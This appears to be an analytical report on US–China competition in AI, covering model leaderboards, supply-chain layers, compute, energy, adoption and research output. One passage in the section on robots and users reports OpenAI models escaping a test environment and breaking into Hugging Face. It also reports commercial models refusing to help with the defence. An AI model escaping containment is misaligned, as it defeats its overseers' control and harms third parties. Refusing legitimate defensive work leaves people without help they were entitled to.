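These long leads overstate how long OpenAI could have stayed ahead without releasing a better model. It led for 180 days from December 2025, but it released three more record-setting models in that time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came within 0.1 point of GPT-5.2 Pro after 56 days, and Claude Opus 4.7 would have taken the lead after 126 days if OpenAI had stopped at GPT-5.2 Pro.

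Several of the changes in the table are also too small to be certain. The clearest example is Fable 5's lead over GPT-5.5 Pro. Epoch AI's first score for Fable 5, in June, put it ahead by 161 to 160, according to ProPakistani. Fable 5 was 0.3 points behind in Epoch AI's August data and 0.8 points ahead by September. On the August figures, Anthropic would have led for 2 days instead of 86, between the releases of Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

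A firm that has just taken first place shouldn't plan on keeping it for long. Anthropic's and Google's completed leads lasted between 16 and 86 days. The two most recent completed leads, one held by Anthropic and one by OpenAI, each lasted less than three months.

### Two firms in front of everyone else

The same September data show how the distances between American firms compare with the distance to China.

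| Firm | Country | Best model | ECI | Points behind Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | – |
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.8 |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 5.2 |
| Google | United States | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5.4 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 6.1 |
| xAI | United States | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 6.3 |
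| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4 Pro (August version) | 155.2 | 7.3 |
| Meta | United States | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 7.3 |

The five American firms were spread over 7.3 points, more than the 5.2 points between the best American and the best Chinese model. Below OpenAI, Chinese and American firms alternated, and those six firms were within 2.2 points of one another. That is less than the margin of error on most of their scores, so their order is weak evidence of which firm was ahead.

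America's lead over China on that date came entirely from Anthropic and OpenAI. Without them, the best American model would have been 0.2 points behind Kimi K3. Three Chinese firms were level with Meta or ahead of it.

Google's place in the table partly reflects its release schedule. Its best-scoring model was from the Flash series, which is smaller and cheaper than its Pro series, and Google had not released a new Pro model since February. The Gemini 4 models then brought Google close to the top two. On the Artificial Analysis index in November, Anthropic scored 65, OpenAI 62 and Google somewhere between 58 and 62. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had scored 55 in October.

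Meta was much further behind, with a score of 44 for Muse Wonder. Artificial Analysis had not scored the stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, and Meta claimed state-of-the-art results for its new models on agent tasks. Based on Muse Wonder's score, the four American firms spanned 21 points, about twice the gap between Anthropic and Moonshot.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

These rankings cover only models that outside testers could use, and the firms often have stronger ones that testers can't. If scaling01's estimate of 161 is right, the restricted Mythos Preview scored about 2 points higher than the best public model on the day Anthropic announced it. Anthropic would then have taken first place on 7 April, two months before it did so publicly with Fable 5, and lost it to GPT-5.5 Pro after 16 days.

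Even a released model can show less than its developer's full capabilities. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable 5.2 and the restricted Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that such safeguards on the earlier Fable 5 sent about 8 percent of the tasks in the Artificial Analysis index to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 will have solved many of them, so the effect on the score was probably small, but even a small effect could matter when comparing Anthropic and OpenAI, which were only 3 points apart in November.

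There is no good public estimate of how long firms use a model internally before they release it, but the time between announcement and release gives a minimum. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it 117 days later. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 63 days before it released Fable 5, a model of the same class. The true delays are longer, because a firm has a working model before it announces one. For example, Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 helped its engineers with software migrations during prerelease testing, though it doesn't say for how long.

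Researchers outside Anthropic sometimes get access to its unreleased models too. On 7 November, Linford (2026) reported in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* that a research system built on one such model had proved a quantum conjecture from 2008 by its third day. The model may have been Fable 5.2, which came out two days later, or something stronger.

The best evidence about what happens inside Anthropic comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

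The faster a firm improves, the more progress a given release delay hides. At 14 ECI points a year, keeping a model internal for two months hides a gain of about 2.3 points. If the rate doubled, the same delay would hide 4.7 points, nearly all of Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-6 Astra. METR did not measure progress in ECI points, so this is only an illustration. The public gaps between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are between 0 and 5 points, so the ranking of their internal models could easily differ from the published one.

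METR's estimate doesn't settle that order because it compares Anthropic with its own past, not with OpenAI. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. Rivals therefore still have to guess Anthropic's internal position from its releases. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, racing in secret is advantageous under this condition.

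Internal use also changes what a firm gives up when it delays a release. If Anthropic had delayed Fable 5.2 by a month, it would have lost sales and its place in the rankings, but its researchers could have kept using the model to build the next one. A delayed release therefore need not slow a firm's development, and a firm worried about rivals can delay longer than the 8 days suggest. But the extra month would have done little about any danger that arises while the firm is using the model internally. To reduce that danger, Anthropic would have had to limit its own use of the model, and then it could have fallen behind in research as well as in sales.

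## From minerals to robots: the lead at each layer of the value chain

Anthropic and OpenAI can overtake each other within days, but both depend on chips, memory and electricity that other companies supply, often from other countries. Those layers of the value chain have their own leaders. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a report by the research firm Rhodium Group (Goujon, Reynolds et al., 2026), scores eight layers, from minerals to software, to compare China with a US-led bloc it calls "G7+". The bloc consists of the G7 countries, the rest of the European Union, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel.

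### Market shares on a scale from 0 to 4

A score of 4 means a side dominates a market, and 0 means it depends on others. For most products, the score is the market share multiplied by four. G7+ countries make 98 percent of the machines that implant ions in silicon, a step in chip production, so they score 0.98 × 4 = 3.9 for that product. Goujon and colleagues average the product scores into sublayer scores, and the sublayer scores into layer scores. In semiconductors, the G7+ countries score 3.5 for production machines, 3.7 for materials, 2.0 for older types of chip, 3.6 for the most advanced chips and 3.1 for memory, so their score for the layer is 3.2.

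| Layer | G7+ | United States alone | China | Verdict on G7+ and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3.0 | China dominant |
| Energy | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.6 | China leads |
| Semiconductors | 3.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | G7+ dominant |
| Cloud infrastructure | 3.1 | 3.1 | 0.9 | G7+ dominant |
| AI models | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.7 | Parity |
| Connectivity (mobile networks, cables) | 2.3 | 0.5 | 1.7 | G7+ slight edge |
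| Connected devices | 1.2 | 0.1 | 2.6 | China dominant |
| Applications and services | 3.1 | 2.9 | 0.8 | G7+ dominant |

China is behind the bloc at four layers, ahead at three and level at one. Against the United States alone, it is ahead at five layers and behind at three. The largest change is in semiconductors, where the bloc leads China by 2.6 points but the United States alone leads by 0.1, because most of the bloc's production is in places such as Taiwan, South Korea and Japan.

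The US government can't use the bloc's lead as if it were its own. Rhodium Group describes a bill before Congress, the MATCH Act, that would force allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict the servicing of chip-making machines in China. Congress would have little need for such a law if the bloc's members already acted together.

### Averages and weakest links

Rhodium Group doesn't combine the eight layers into one number. A simple average gives the bloc about 2.2, China 1.7 and the United States 1.3. An average of only semiconductors, cloud and models, the layers that get most of the attention in Washington, gives the United States 2.1 and China 1.4. Whether China or the United States is ahead therefore depends on which layers are included.

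Goujon and colleagues chose the longer list because they think the narrow one "disproportionately flatters areas of US strength". But the longer list can overstate China's strength, because it gives phones, cars and drones together the same weight as all semiconductors, even though developers don't use those products to train frontier models.

Any average across layers can also mislead, because in a supply chain strength at one layer often doesn't make up for weakness at another. Germanium goes into the cores of fibre-optic cables, and a rack of AI chips can need dozens of times more fibre than an ordinary server rack. China produces about 79 percent of the world's germanium. If China stopped exporting it, new data centres could stall however many chips their owners had bought.

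If we instead rank the three by their weakest layer, China comes first with 0.6, followed by the bloc with 0.3 and the United States with 0.1. This fits Goujon and colleagues' judgment that only China has a credible path to supplying most of the chain by itself.

Market shares are an imperfect measure of this kind of dependence because they don't show how hard some materials would be to replace. *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) puts China's share of the equipment and materials that US chipmakers buy at just over 5 percent, but China has some 90 percent of the rare earths needed to make chips. China is dependent too. In an October 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, it was 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in semiconductor supply as the United States.

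Goujon and colleagues cite an International Energy Agency estimate that a rare-earth mining project outside China takes about eight years on average. China's lead in minerals is therefore much harder to close quickly than an eight-month lead in models.

### What the scores leave out

Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, adds almost nothing to the American semiconductor score. The five sublayers cover machines, materials and production but not design, and Rhodium Group's index assigns most products to the place where they are made. An American company's phone assembled in China counts as Chinese for the same reason. The index assigns AI models, however, according to where the developer is headquartered.

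In a second index, a country's position depends heavily on whether one counts its companies or the production on its territory. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) splits the AI supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements. Swiss companies hold nine positions, but production on Swiss territory accounts for only one. Vietnam has one position through its own firms and four through production on its territory. Liu and Turobov caution that neither kind of connection proves that the government controls the activity.

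The score for AI models, which puts the two countries near parity, averages capability benchmarks with downloads of open-weight models. Chinese models had 41 percent of the downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in 2025, and American models had 31 percent. Those shares would give download scores of 1.6 and 1.2. To reach overall scores of 2.7 and 2.5, both countries would need about 3.8 for capability. China's small lead at this layer therefore seems to come from downloads alone. Its best models trail America's by months, but that lag hardly affects the score.

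The connectivity score is less clear. The bloc scores 2.0 for mobile network equipment, 3.5 for undersea cables and 2.4 for the equipment that links networks together, while China scores 2.0, 0.4 and 1.5. Under Rhodium Group's own rule, these average 2.6 for the bloc and 1.3 for China, not the published 2.3 and 1.7, so the bloc's "slight edge" would be about twice as large.

### Four ways to count a chip

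The cloud layer depends mostly on computing power, which many people treat as the best single indicator of a country's position in AI. In spring 2025, Epoch AI estimated that about three quarters of the capacity of the world's AI clusters was in the United States and 15 percent was in China. Its newest figures, from October 2026, are 72 percent for the United States and about 10 percent for China.

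The estimates of 75 and 72 percent for the American share aren't directly comparable, because the older one covered known clusters, while the newer one uses customs records to follow chips sold since 2022. Within the newer data, the American share is rising. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the United States obtained 78 percent of new capacity in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that new capacity grows about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the past year's chips soon provide more capacity than all earlier ones combined, so the American share of total capacity should move toward its share of new capacity.

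Counting chips instead of computing power nearly doubles China's share, from 10 to 18 percent. The average chip in China is evidently about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere, which has been attributed to weaker chip models and export controls.

All of these figures go by where the chips are. Other rules give other leaders.

| How the chips are assigned | Leader | Share |
|---|---|---|
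| Location | United States | 72%, against about 10% in China |
| Owner | United States | at least 71%, against about 11% for China |
| Designer | United States | over 60% for Nvidia alone |
| Factory | Taiwan | almost every leading AI chip |

The ownership figure comes from Epoch AI, which found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Including other American owners would raise the US share. The 71 percent is close to the 72 percent by location only by coincidence, since a Microsoft server in Ireland counts as American by owner and Irish by location. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* takes China's 11 percent from Epoch AI's data. That figure measures electricity use, so it overstates China's share of computing power, because Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work.

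When compute is counted by chip designer, Stanford HAI attributes more than 60 percent of the total to Nvidia, much of the rest to Google and Amazon, and a small but growing share to Huawei. But one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the leading chips, so the United States has very little of the compute when it is counted by where the chips are made, though it leads under the other three counting rules.

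Each rule suits a different question. A data centre's location matters to a country that wants to tax it or switch it off. Where a chip was designed matters for American export law, which can apply to Nvidia chips abroad, and where it was made matters most if a war or blockade cuts off Taiwan.

None of the four rules identifies who uses the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* warns that most frontier developers don't own the chips they train on. Chinese companies can also rent servers abroad, and those servers count as foreign by both location and owner. Some chips never appear in the official figures for China. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in computing power equal to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia,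 while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese compute as lower bounds.

National shares also don't help much in comparing firms. Epoch AI found that much of the world's AI compute is not used at the top frontier labs, so the seven-to-one ratio between the two countries may not hold between OpenAI and Moonshot.

### Ten times the spending, several months of lead

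American AI companies spent five times as much on data centres as Chinese ones in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025, according to Rhodium Group. The ratio between individual firms can be much smaller. Kyle Chan, an analyst of Chinese technology, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Microsoft's spending was between four and five times Alibaba's planned yearly average.

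Spending is also a poor guide to the lead in models, which narrowed on most measures over the same period. Stanford HAI found that the world's AI computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If American capacity grew at the same rate, a sevenfold gap in compute equals about 20 months of growth, while most estimates put China's lag in models during 2026 at four to nine months.

Rhodium Group's explanation is that Chinese firms got more out of their chips, trained on the answers of American models, smuggled hardware and used gaps in the export rules. As tilmanr and Schaeffer pointed out, most of these methods depend on American technology. The compute gap may therefore be a better guide to how fast Chinese firms could advance on their own than to how far behind they are today.

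Chinese developers feel the shortage of compute. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that the largest American models had 800 billion active parameters (those used to process any one piece of text), while Chinese developers were stuck at tens of billions. Rhodium Group estimates that only 50 to 100 billion of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters are active at a time. Liang also blamed the compute shortage for the gap in talent, because researchers prefer laboratories where they can run many experiments.

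### Memory as the bottleneck

China could solve part of this problem by making more chips, but estimates of how many it can make vary widely. An AI chip needs a processor and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of memory chips stacked and placed next to the processor so that data reaches it fast enough. The Chinese foundry SMIC can make the processors. Rhodium Group estimates that SMIC could produce enough for 1.2 million of Huawei's Ascend chips in 2027 if production went badly and Huawei used a quarter of the relevant capacity for them. If half the processors worked and Huawei used half the capacity, SMIC could produce enough for more than 6 million.

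Even the higher figure would not put China level with Nvidia, though it is comparable to the 6 million Blackwell chips Nvidia shipped in the year to September 2025. An Ascend chip is less powerful than a Blackwell chip, and Nvidia's output is growing quickly. A usable AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung supply about 85 percent of the world's HBM, and the American firm Micron supplies the other 15 percent. The United States bans sales of HBM to China. The Chinese company CXMT was aiming to mass-produce an older generation of HBM in 2026 but had not yet proved that it could.

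Estimates that measure computing power are therefore much lower:

- Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory, the share could drop to about 1 percent by 2028.
- David Feith cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, of between 62,000 and 160,000 top-end chip equivalents from Huawei in 2026, against 6.89 million for the United States. That is 1 to 2 percent.

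The second estimate counts the 6.89 million chips as American production, but most of them are American only in their design. If they were counted by where they were manufactured, most would be Taiwanese.

Huawei accounts for a small share of world output, but Epoch AI reported in spring 2026 that it had overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least by the chips' rated speed. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only an estimated 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

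### From 280 gigawatts to 110

Electricity is the layer where China's advantage looks most useful for AI. Goujon and colleagues estimate that by 2030 China will have enough spare power for 280 gigawatts (GW) of data centres, more than twice as much as the United States. China has been adding roughly 100 GW of coal capacity a year, and most of the plants run well under half the time.

A gigawatt does less work in a Chinese data centre, however. Huawei's best system needs 2.5 times as much energy as a comparable Nvidia system for the same amount of computing. If that ratio holds until 2030, China's power supply is worth

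280 ÷ 2.5 = 112 GW,

or about 110 GW of data centres with Nvidia's hardware.

This correction, which measures electricity by how much computing it can support, moves the lead in this layer from China to the G7+. China's energy score of 1.6 corresponds to 40 percent of the world's available supply, so the world total would be about 700 GW, of which the bloc would have roughly 230 and the United States 105. Replacing China's 280 GW with 112 lowers the world total to about 530. China's score then falls to 0.8, level with the United States, and the bloc's rises to 1.7.

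Even 110 GW is far more than China could use with its own chips. If each Ascend chip needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, then at Rhodium Group's optimistic rate of 6 million chips a year, China would fill 12 GW of data centres annually, or 48 GW from 2027 to 2030. That is about a sixth of the 280 GW available, even before accounting for the shortage of memory.

A data centre needs both chips and power, so the scarcer of the two limits how much computing it can do. China leads in power but is short of chips, so another coal plant would add almost no computing until the country gets more chips. American companies can get chips more easily but have to wait for grid connections, permits and turbines, so the US lead in chips is a smaller advantage than it looks while power is short.

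If Huawei or its rivals solved the memory problem, China could expand faster than you would expect from its present share of compute, because it would already have the electricity. A government estimating how long its lead will last therefore has more reason to watch Chinese memory production than Chinese power stations.

### Robots, downloads and users

Whether China leads in robots depends on whether that means using them or making them. China leads the world in installing industrial robots, according to MeriTalk's report on Stanford HAI's *AI Index*. But they are the only kind of device for which Rhodium Group puts the bloc ahead, by 2.5 to 1.3, because Japanese and European firms have long dominated production. Chinese suppliers accounted for most installations in China for the first time in 2024. In drones, China leads by 3.8 to 0.2.

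Humanoid robots are a newer market, and Chinese companies are strong suppliers of their parts. Morgan Stanley estimated in early 2025 that Chinese companies made up 63 percent of the supply chain. Replacing all the Chinese parts in Tesla's Optimus robot would raise its cost from $46,000 to $131,000. Tesla could lead in finished robots and still depend on China for parts.

The software figures are similarly split. Chinese open-weight models had more than 2 billion downloads on Hugging Face in 2025, compared with about 1.6 billion for American ones. Alibaba's Qwen models account for more than 1.4 billion of the Chinese downloads, so without Alibaba, China would be well behind. Downloads are also a poor count of users, since an automated system may fetch the same model many times. They are perhaps better evidence that developers are building on the models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) counts over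 100,000 derivatives of Qwen and describes a feedback loop in which wide adoption leads to improvements, which lead to more adoption.

American companies are slightly ahead in finished AI products. In June 2026, the world's top 20 products by monthly users included eight American ones, with a total of over 1.4 billion users, and eleven Chinese ones, with about 1.3 billion. ChatGPT alone had almost 995 million, about 70 percent of the American total. Each country's lead in deployment thus comes from one company, with OpenAI behind the American lead in products and Alibaba behind the Chinese lead in downloads.

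Rhodium Group says customers may choose a weaker model when stronger ones refuse a task. Hugging Face discovered a break-in on its platform, later traced to OpenAI models that had escaped a test environment. The company first asked commercial models for help, but their safeguards made them refuse, so it ran the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on its own machines to contain the attack.

Americans use AI less than this success suggests. The Next Web (2026) reports that the *AI Index* ranks the United States 24th in adoption of generative AI, at 28.3 percent of the population, behind Singapore at 61 percent and the United Arab Emirates at 54 percent. ChatGPT can still rank first because the United States has only about 340 million people, so most of ChatGPT's users must live elsewhere. Ranking by percentage also favours small countries. At those rates, the United States has roughly 96 million users and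 Singapore fewer than 4 million.

Free models spread easily, but they bring in little money for the next training run. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together.

### Ding and Chan on the spread of AI

Whether the robots and users matter more than the best model depends on where national power comes from. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that a technology with very general uses, such as electricity or computing, changes the balance between countries only when it has spread through many industries. That spread takes decades and depends less on a few brilliant inventors than on many ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to their work.

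Ding's evidence comes from past industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in new industries such as chemicals, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding argues that this was because the United States spread machine-based manufacturing more widely. A century later, Japan led in several branches of electronics but did not overtake the United States. These few cases can't settle whether Ding is right, because the countries also differed in size, resources and experience of war.

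If Ding is right, a few months' lead at the frontier gives a country little advantage by itself. A government that believed this would feel less pressure to race for the best model and could accept longer safety tests. It might instead feel pressure to get AI into factories and hospitals quickly, which also has risks.

The theory doesn't automatically favour China. Ding has argued elsewhere that China is better at producing new technology than at spreading it through its economy. America's rank in adoption is a warning sign for the US, but a weak one, because using a chatbot isn't the same as reorganising a factory around AI.

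Chan is more impressed by China's efforts. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, he argues that Chinese companies are competing in efficiency, adoption and physical integration, while American companies concentrate on artificial general intelligence. The Chinese companies do so partly because they lack chips and money, and partly because their government wants it. Beijing wants AI devices, agents and applications to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030, though Rhodium Group finds these targets vague and hard to measure.

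Efficiency means getting more performance from the same hardware. One method is quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely. It can halve the memory that Alibaba's Qwen models use without reducing their performance, which is especially valuable in China, where high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is scarce. Physical integration means putting AI into cars, phones, delivery vehicles and robots, where Chinese firms can draw on nearby suppliers and cheap mass production.

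One of Chan's three races, efficiency, also matters at the frontier, because a more efficient laboratory can train a stronger model on the same chips and partly make up for the compute gap. That advantage may not last, because Chinese laboratories publish many of their methods and American ones can apply them to far more hardware. Chan also acknowledges that distillation may account for some of the apparent efficiency. Chan told Congress that China's best models still lagged by several months or more, so the disagreement with people who stress the frontier is about how much that lag matters.

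### Could the best model outweigh everything else?

The main reply to Ding and Chan is that frontier AI may differ from electricity. Rhodium Group takes this seriously, even though it emphasises the other layers. When Anthropic's Mythos model became able to find unknown flaws in software, Chinese organisations had no comparable model to find and fix flaws in their own software. Zhou Hongyi, who runs the Chinese security company 360, called the result "one-way transparency". Anthropic had not deliberately trained Mythos on hacking data, so similar jumps in ability could follow in biology, chemistry or materials science.

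A frontier lead could also grow by itself if AI does more of the research that produces better AI. METR's assessment of Anthropic is early evidence for this. If that happens, a country with many robots and a slightly older model might fall further behind each month. But in its scenarios for 2028, Anthropic counts adoption and global distribution alongside model intelligence as parts of a commanding lead.

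The two sides consider different timescales, with Ding's process taking decades and the measured lead in models lasting months. For those months to outweigh decades of adoption, the leader would have to use them to do something that followers could not later copy or undo. Finding software flaws is a doubtful example, since followers can fix most of them once their own models catch up. Self-improving AI is a stronger example, but only if its gains come faster than rivals can copy them.

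Self-improvement would also make compute matter more, because AIs need it to do research, and this would favour the United States. Phones and drones would matter less at first. But the leader would still need Taiwanese factories, South Korean memory and Chinese rare earths, and it could not replace any of these in a few months.

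## Counting AI papers and AI researchers by country

Rhodium Group's eight layers leave out the people who design the models. Most attempts to measure that part of the race count research papers or researchers. Many recent counts put China first, though the United States still leads in some. The ranking depends on which papers a count includes, how it divides credit among co-authors, and whether it assigns researchers to the country where they studied or the one where they work.

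### More Chinese papers, more American models

Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its *AI Index Report*, has figures for everything from ordinary papers to notable models.

| Indicator | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| AI papers, 2024 | 17.8% | 7.3% |
| Citations of AI papers, 2024 | 20.6% | 12.6% |
| Presence on the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024 | 41 | 46 |
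| Notable AI models, 2025 | 30 | 50 |

China had 2.4 times as many papers as the United States but only 1.6 times as many citations. The United States had slightly more of the 100 most-cited papers and many more notable models, which Epoch AI selects for advancing the state of the art, for historical importance or for a high citation rate. China also received 74 percent of the AI patents granted in 2024, compared with 12 percent for the United States, but American patents from 2010 to 2024 received 52 percent of all later citations, compared with 30 percent for Chinese patents.

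The exact shares are less certain than the countries' order. Stanford HAI counts only English-language papers, and 39 percent of those from 2024 have no known country. Leaving out those papers raises China's share to 29 percent and America's to 12 percent. The number of notable models also changes, probably because Epoch AI keeps adding models to its database. On its website, Stanford HAI lists 59 notable models for the United States and 35 for China, which leaves the ratio at about 1.7.

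A different database gives China a much larger share of citations. According to Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined*, the research data company Digital Science found that China's output in 2024 matched that of the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union combined, and that China received over 40 percent of citation attention. Stanford HAI's figures for output are consistent with this (17.8 percent for China, 18.4 for the United States and Europe together), but its citation share for China is half as large as Digital Science's.

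### One paper with five authors

Authors from several countries often write a paper together, so every count needs a rule for dividing the credit. Suppose three of a paper's five authors work at Chinese universities, one works at an American university, and one has posts at both an American and a Singaporean university.

- Under full counting, every country on the paper gets one whole paper: China 1, the United States 1, Singapore 1.
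- Under fractional counting, each author is worth a fifth of the paper, and the author with two posts splits that fifth. China gets 0.6, the United States 0.3 and Singapore 0.1.

Stanford HAI uses full counting. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, uses fractional counting for its Critical Technology Tracker (ASPI, 2024).

The counting rule can decide which country ranks first. In a hypothetical set of 100 papers, 35 have only American authors, 30 have only Chinese authors, and 35 have four Chinese authors and one American each. Full counting credits each country with every paper it contributed to, which puts the United States ahead by 70 to 65. Fractional counting divides the credit for each paper equally among its authors, which puts China ahead by 58 to 42. Joint papers are common, and Digital Science found that China is the strongest research partner of the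 United States.

Stanford HAI lists Hong Kong separately from mainland China, and 15 of the 100 most-cited papers of 2024 had an author based there. If at least six of those papers had no mainland author, counting Hong Kong as part of China would put China ahead of the United States.

At the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference, mainland China accounted for about 44 percent of the total among the top 50 institutions, Xin reported in the South China Morning Post. Hong Kong had another 7.7 percent, so the two together had a majority.

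### The top tenth and the top twenty-fifth

ASPI counts only the most-cited 10 percent of papers in each field, over five-year periods. For 2021 to 2025, China published the most such papers in 69 of 74 technologies, up from 66 in the previous update, according to The Strategist's *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker*. In machine learning, China had more than three times as many as the second-place country, and at least eight of the ten leading institutions.

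A stricter cut-off can reverse the countries' order. AI World's *Most ICLR papers written in China* (2026) compared ordinary ICLR papers, presented as posters, with the 4 percent chosen for talks. Chinese institutions had about 40 percent of the author affiliations on posters and American ones about 30 percent. For talks, the shares were reversed. This test differs from ASPI's in more than strictness, because the conference chooses talks before anyone knows how often researchers will cite the papers.

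American institutions also did best at the very top eight years earlier. MacroPolo (2019), a think tank that studied China's economy, found that 10 of the 113 authors credited on talks at the 2018 NeurIPS conference (9 percent) were born in China, compared with about 25 percent in a broader upper tier. All ten worked at American institutions or were about to join one. By 2026, Chinese institutions had gained substantially even in the category where they were still behind.

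The choice of subfield also matters. In natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, the United States narrowly led ASPI's count for 2020 to 2024 but lost the lead to China in the count for 2021 to 2025. The two counts share four of their five years, so China had probably passed the United States in yearly output some time before it took the lead in the five-year count.

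### How much the leading companies still publish

Universities write most AI papers, but companies make nearly all the frontier models. Stanford HAI attributes 68 percent of AI papers in 2024 to academia and 11.5 percent to industry. In 2025, companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models and universities produced one.

Industry also accounts for less of the most influential research, with 19 of the 100 most-cited papers of 2022 but only 6 of those of 2024. These counts somewhat overstate the decline because they exclude papers that companies wrote with universities, which form a separate category. Google alone appears on 7 of the 2024 papers and Microsoft on 5, so some of those papers must have had university coauthors.

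Frontier AI companies differ greatly in how much they publish. Google had the second-most author affiliations at NeurIPS 2025, behind Tsinghua University, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. OpenAI and Anthropic had the two best models on the ECI in September 2026, but Stanford HAI lists neither among the leading organisations for highly cited papers.

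When frontier companies describe a model, they often leave out the details rivals would most like to know. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters, the amount of training data or the training time for several of their largest models. Developers released open-source training code for only 4 of the 95 notable models.

The Economist suggests two reasons why paper counts may favour China. Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, and working on open models may encourage Chinese developers to publish, while leading American researchers increasingly work in secretive laboratories. If an American professor joins OpenAI and stops publishing, America's share of papers falls, but its ability to build models may well rise.

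### Did earlier papers predict later models?

ASPI (2023) warned that Western democracies were losing the global technological competition. ASPI uses the papers in its tracker as a sign of a country's future technological level, not as a measure of its current abilities. There is now enough data on AI models for a rough test of whether papers predict that level.

In the tracker's count for 2020 to 2024, China led in machine learning, while the United States still led in natural language processing. No Chinese model had taken first place on the ECI by November 2026, so of the two counts, only the one for natural language processing would have given a correct forecast. Choosing between them in advance would have been hard because language models belong to both fields.

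Total papers and citations were poor predictors of how many notable models a region produced. In 2024 Europe had more of both than the United States, but in 2025 it produced 2 notable models while the United States produced 50.

Counts of the most-cited papers were a better predictor of notable models. The United States appeared on 64 of the top 100 papers in 2021 and China on 33, a ratio of 1.9, which is close to the ratio of 1.7 in notable models four years later. This is only one comparison between two countries, though, and it is partly circular because some models count as notable for their citations. If the relationship held, the 2024 figures of 46 for the United States and 41 for China would imply that the United States will produce about 1.1 times as many notable models as China in 2028.

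Counts of papers and researchers don't predict how many months one country is ahead of another. China's share of the researchers at the top conference nearly quadrupled between 2019 and 2025, but its lag on the ECI has ranged from 4 to 14 months since 2023, with no steady decline. More researchers may not help much without enough computing power.

### The same authors by origin and by workplace

That share of researchers comes from studies of NeurIPS, the largest AI conference. MacroPolo sampled authors from 2019 and 2022 and recorded where each one earned a first degree, went to graduate school and found work. It used the first degree as a stand-in for country of origin, so a Canadian who earned one in Beijing would count as Chinese. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) reports that the share with first degrees from China rose from 29 percent in 2019 to 47 percent in 2022.

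MacroPolo closed in 2025, and the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, continued the series. Its *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* covers more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors at NeurIPS 2025. The Economist separately examined 600 papers from the same conference, which had almost 4,000 authors.

| NeurIPS authors | First degree in China | Working in China | Working in the United States |
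|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 29% | 11% | 59% |
| 2022 | 47% | 27–28% | 42–46% |
| 2025 (Carnegie Endowment) | 57% | 41% | 34% |
| 2025 (The Economist) | 51% | 37% | 32% |

The ranges for 2022 come from two Carnegie publications. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) gives 42 percent for the United States, and the newer study gives 46.4 percent, according to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. The two counts for 2025 also differ by up to six points. China's lead by workplace is seven points in one count and five in the other, so it is probably real but not much larger than the differences between studies.

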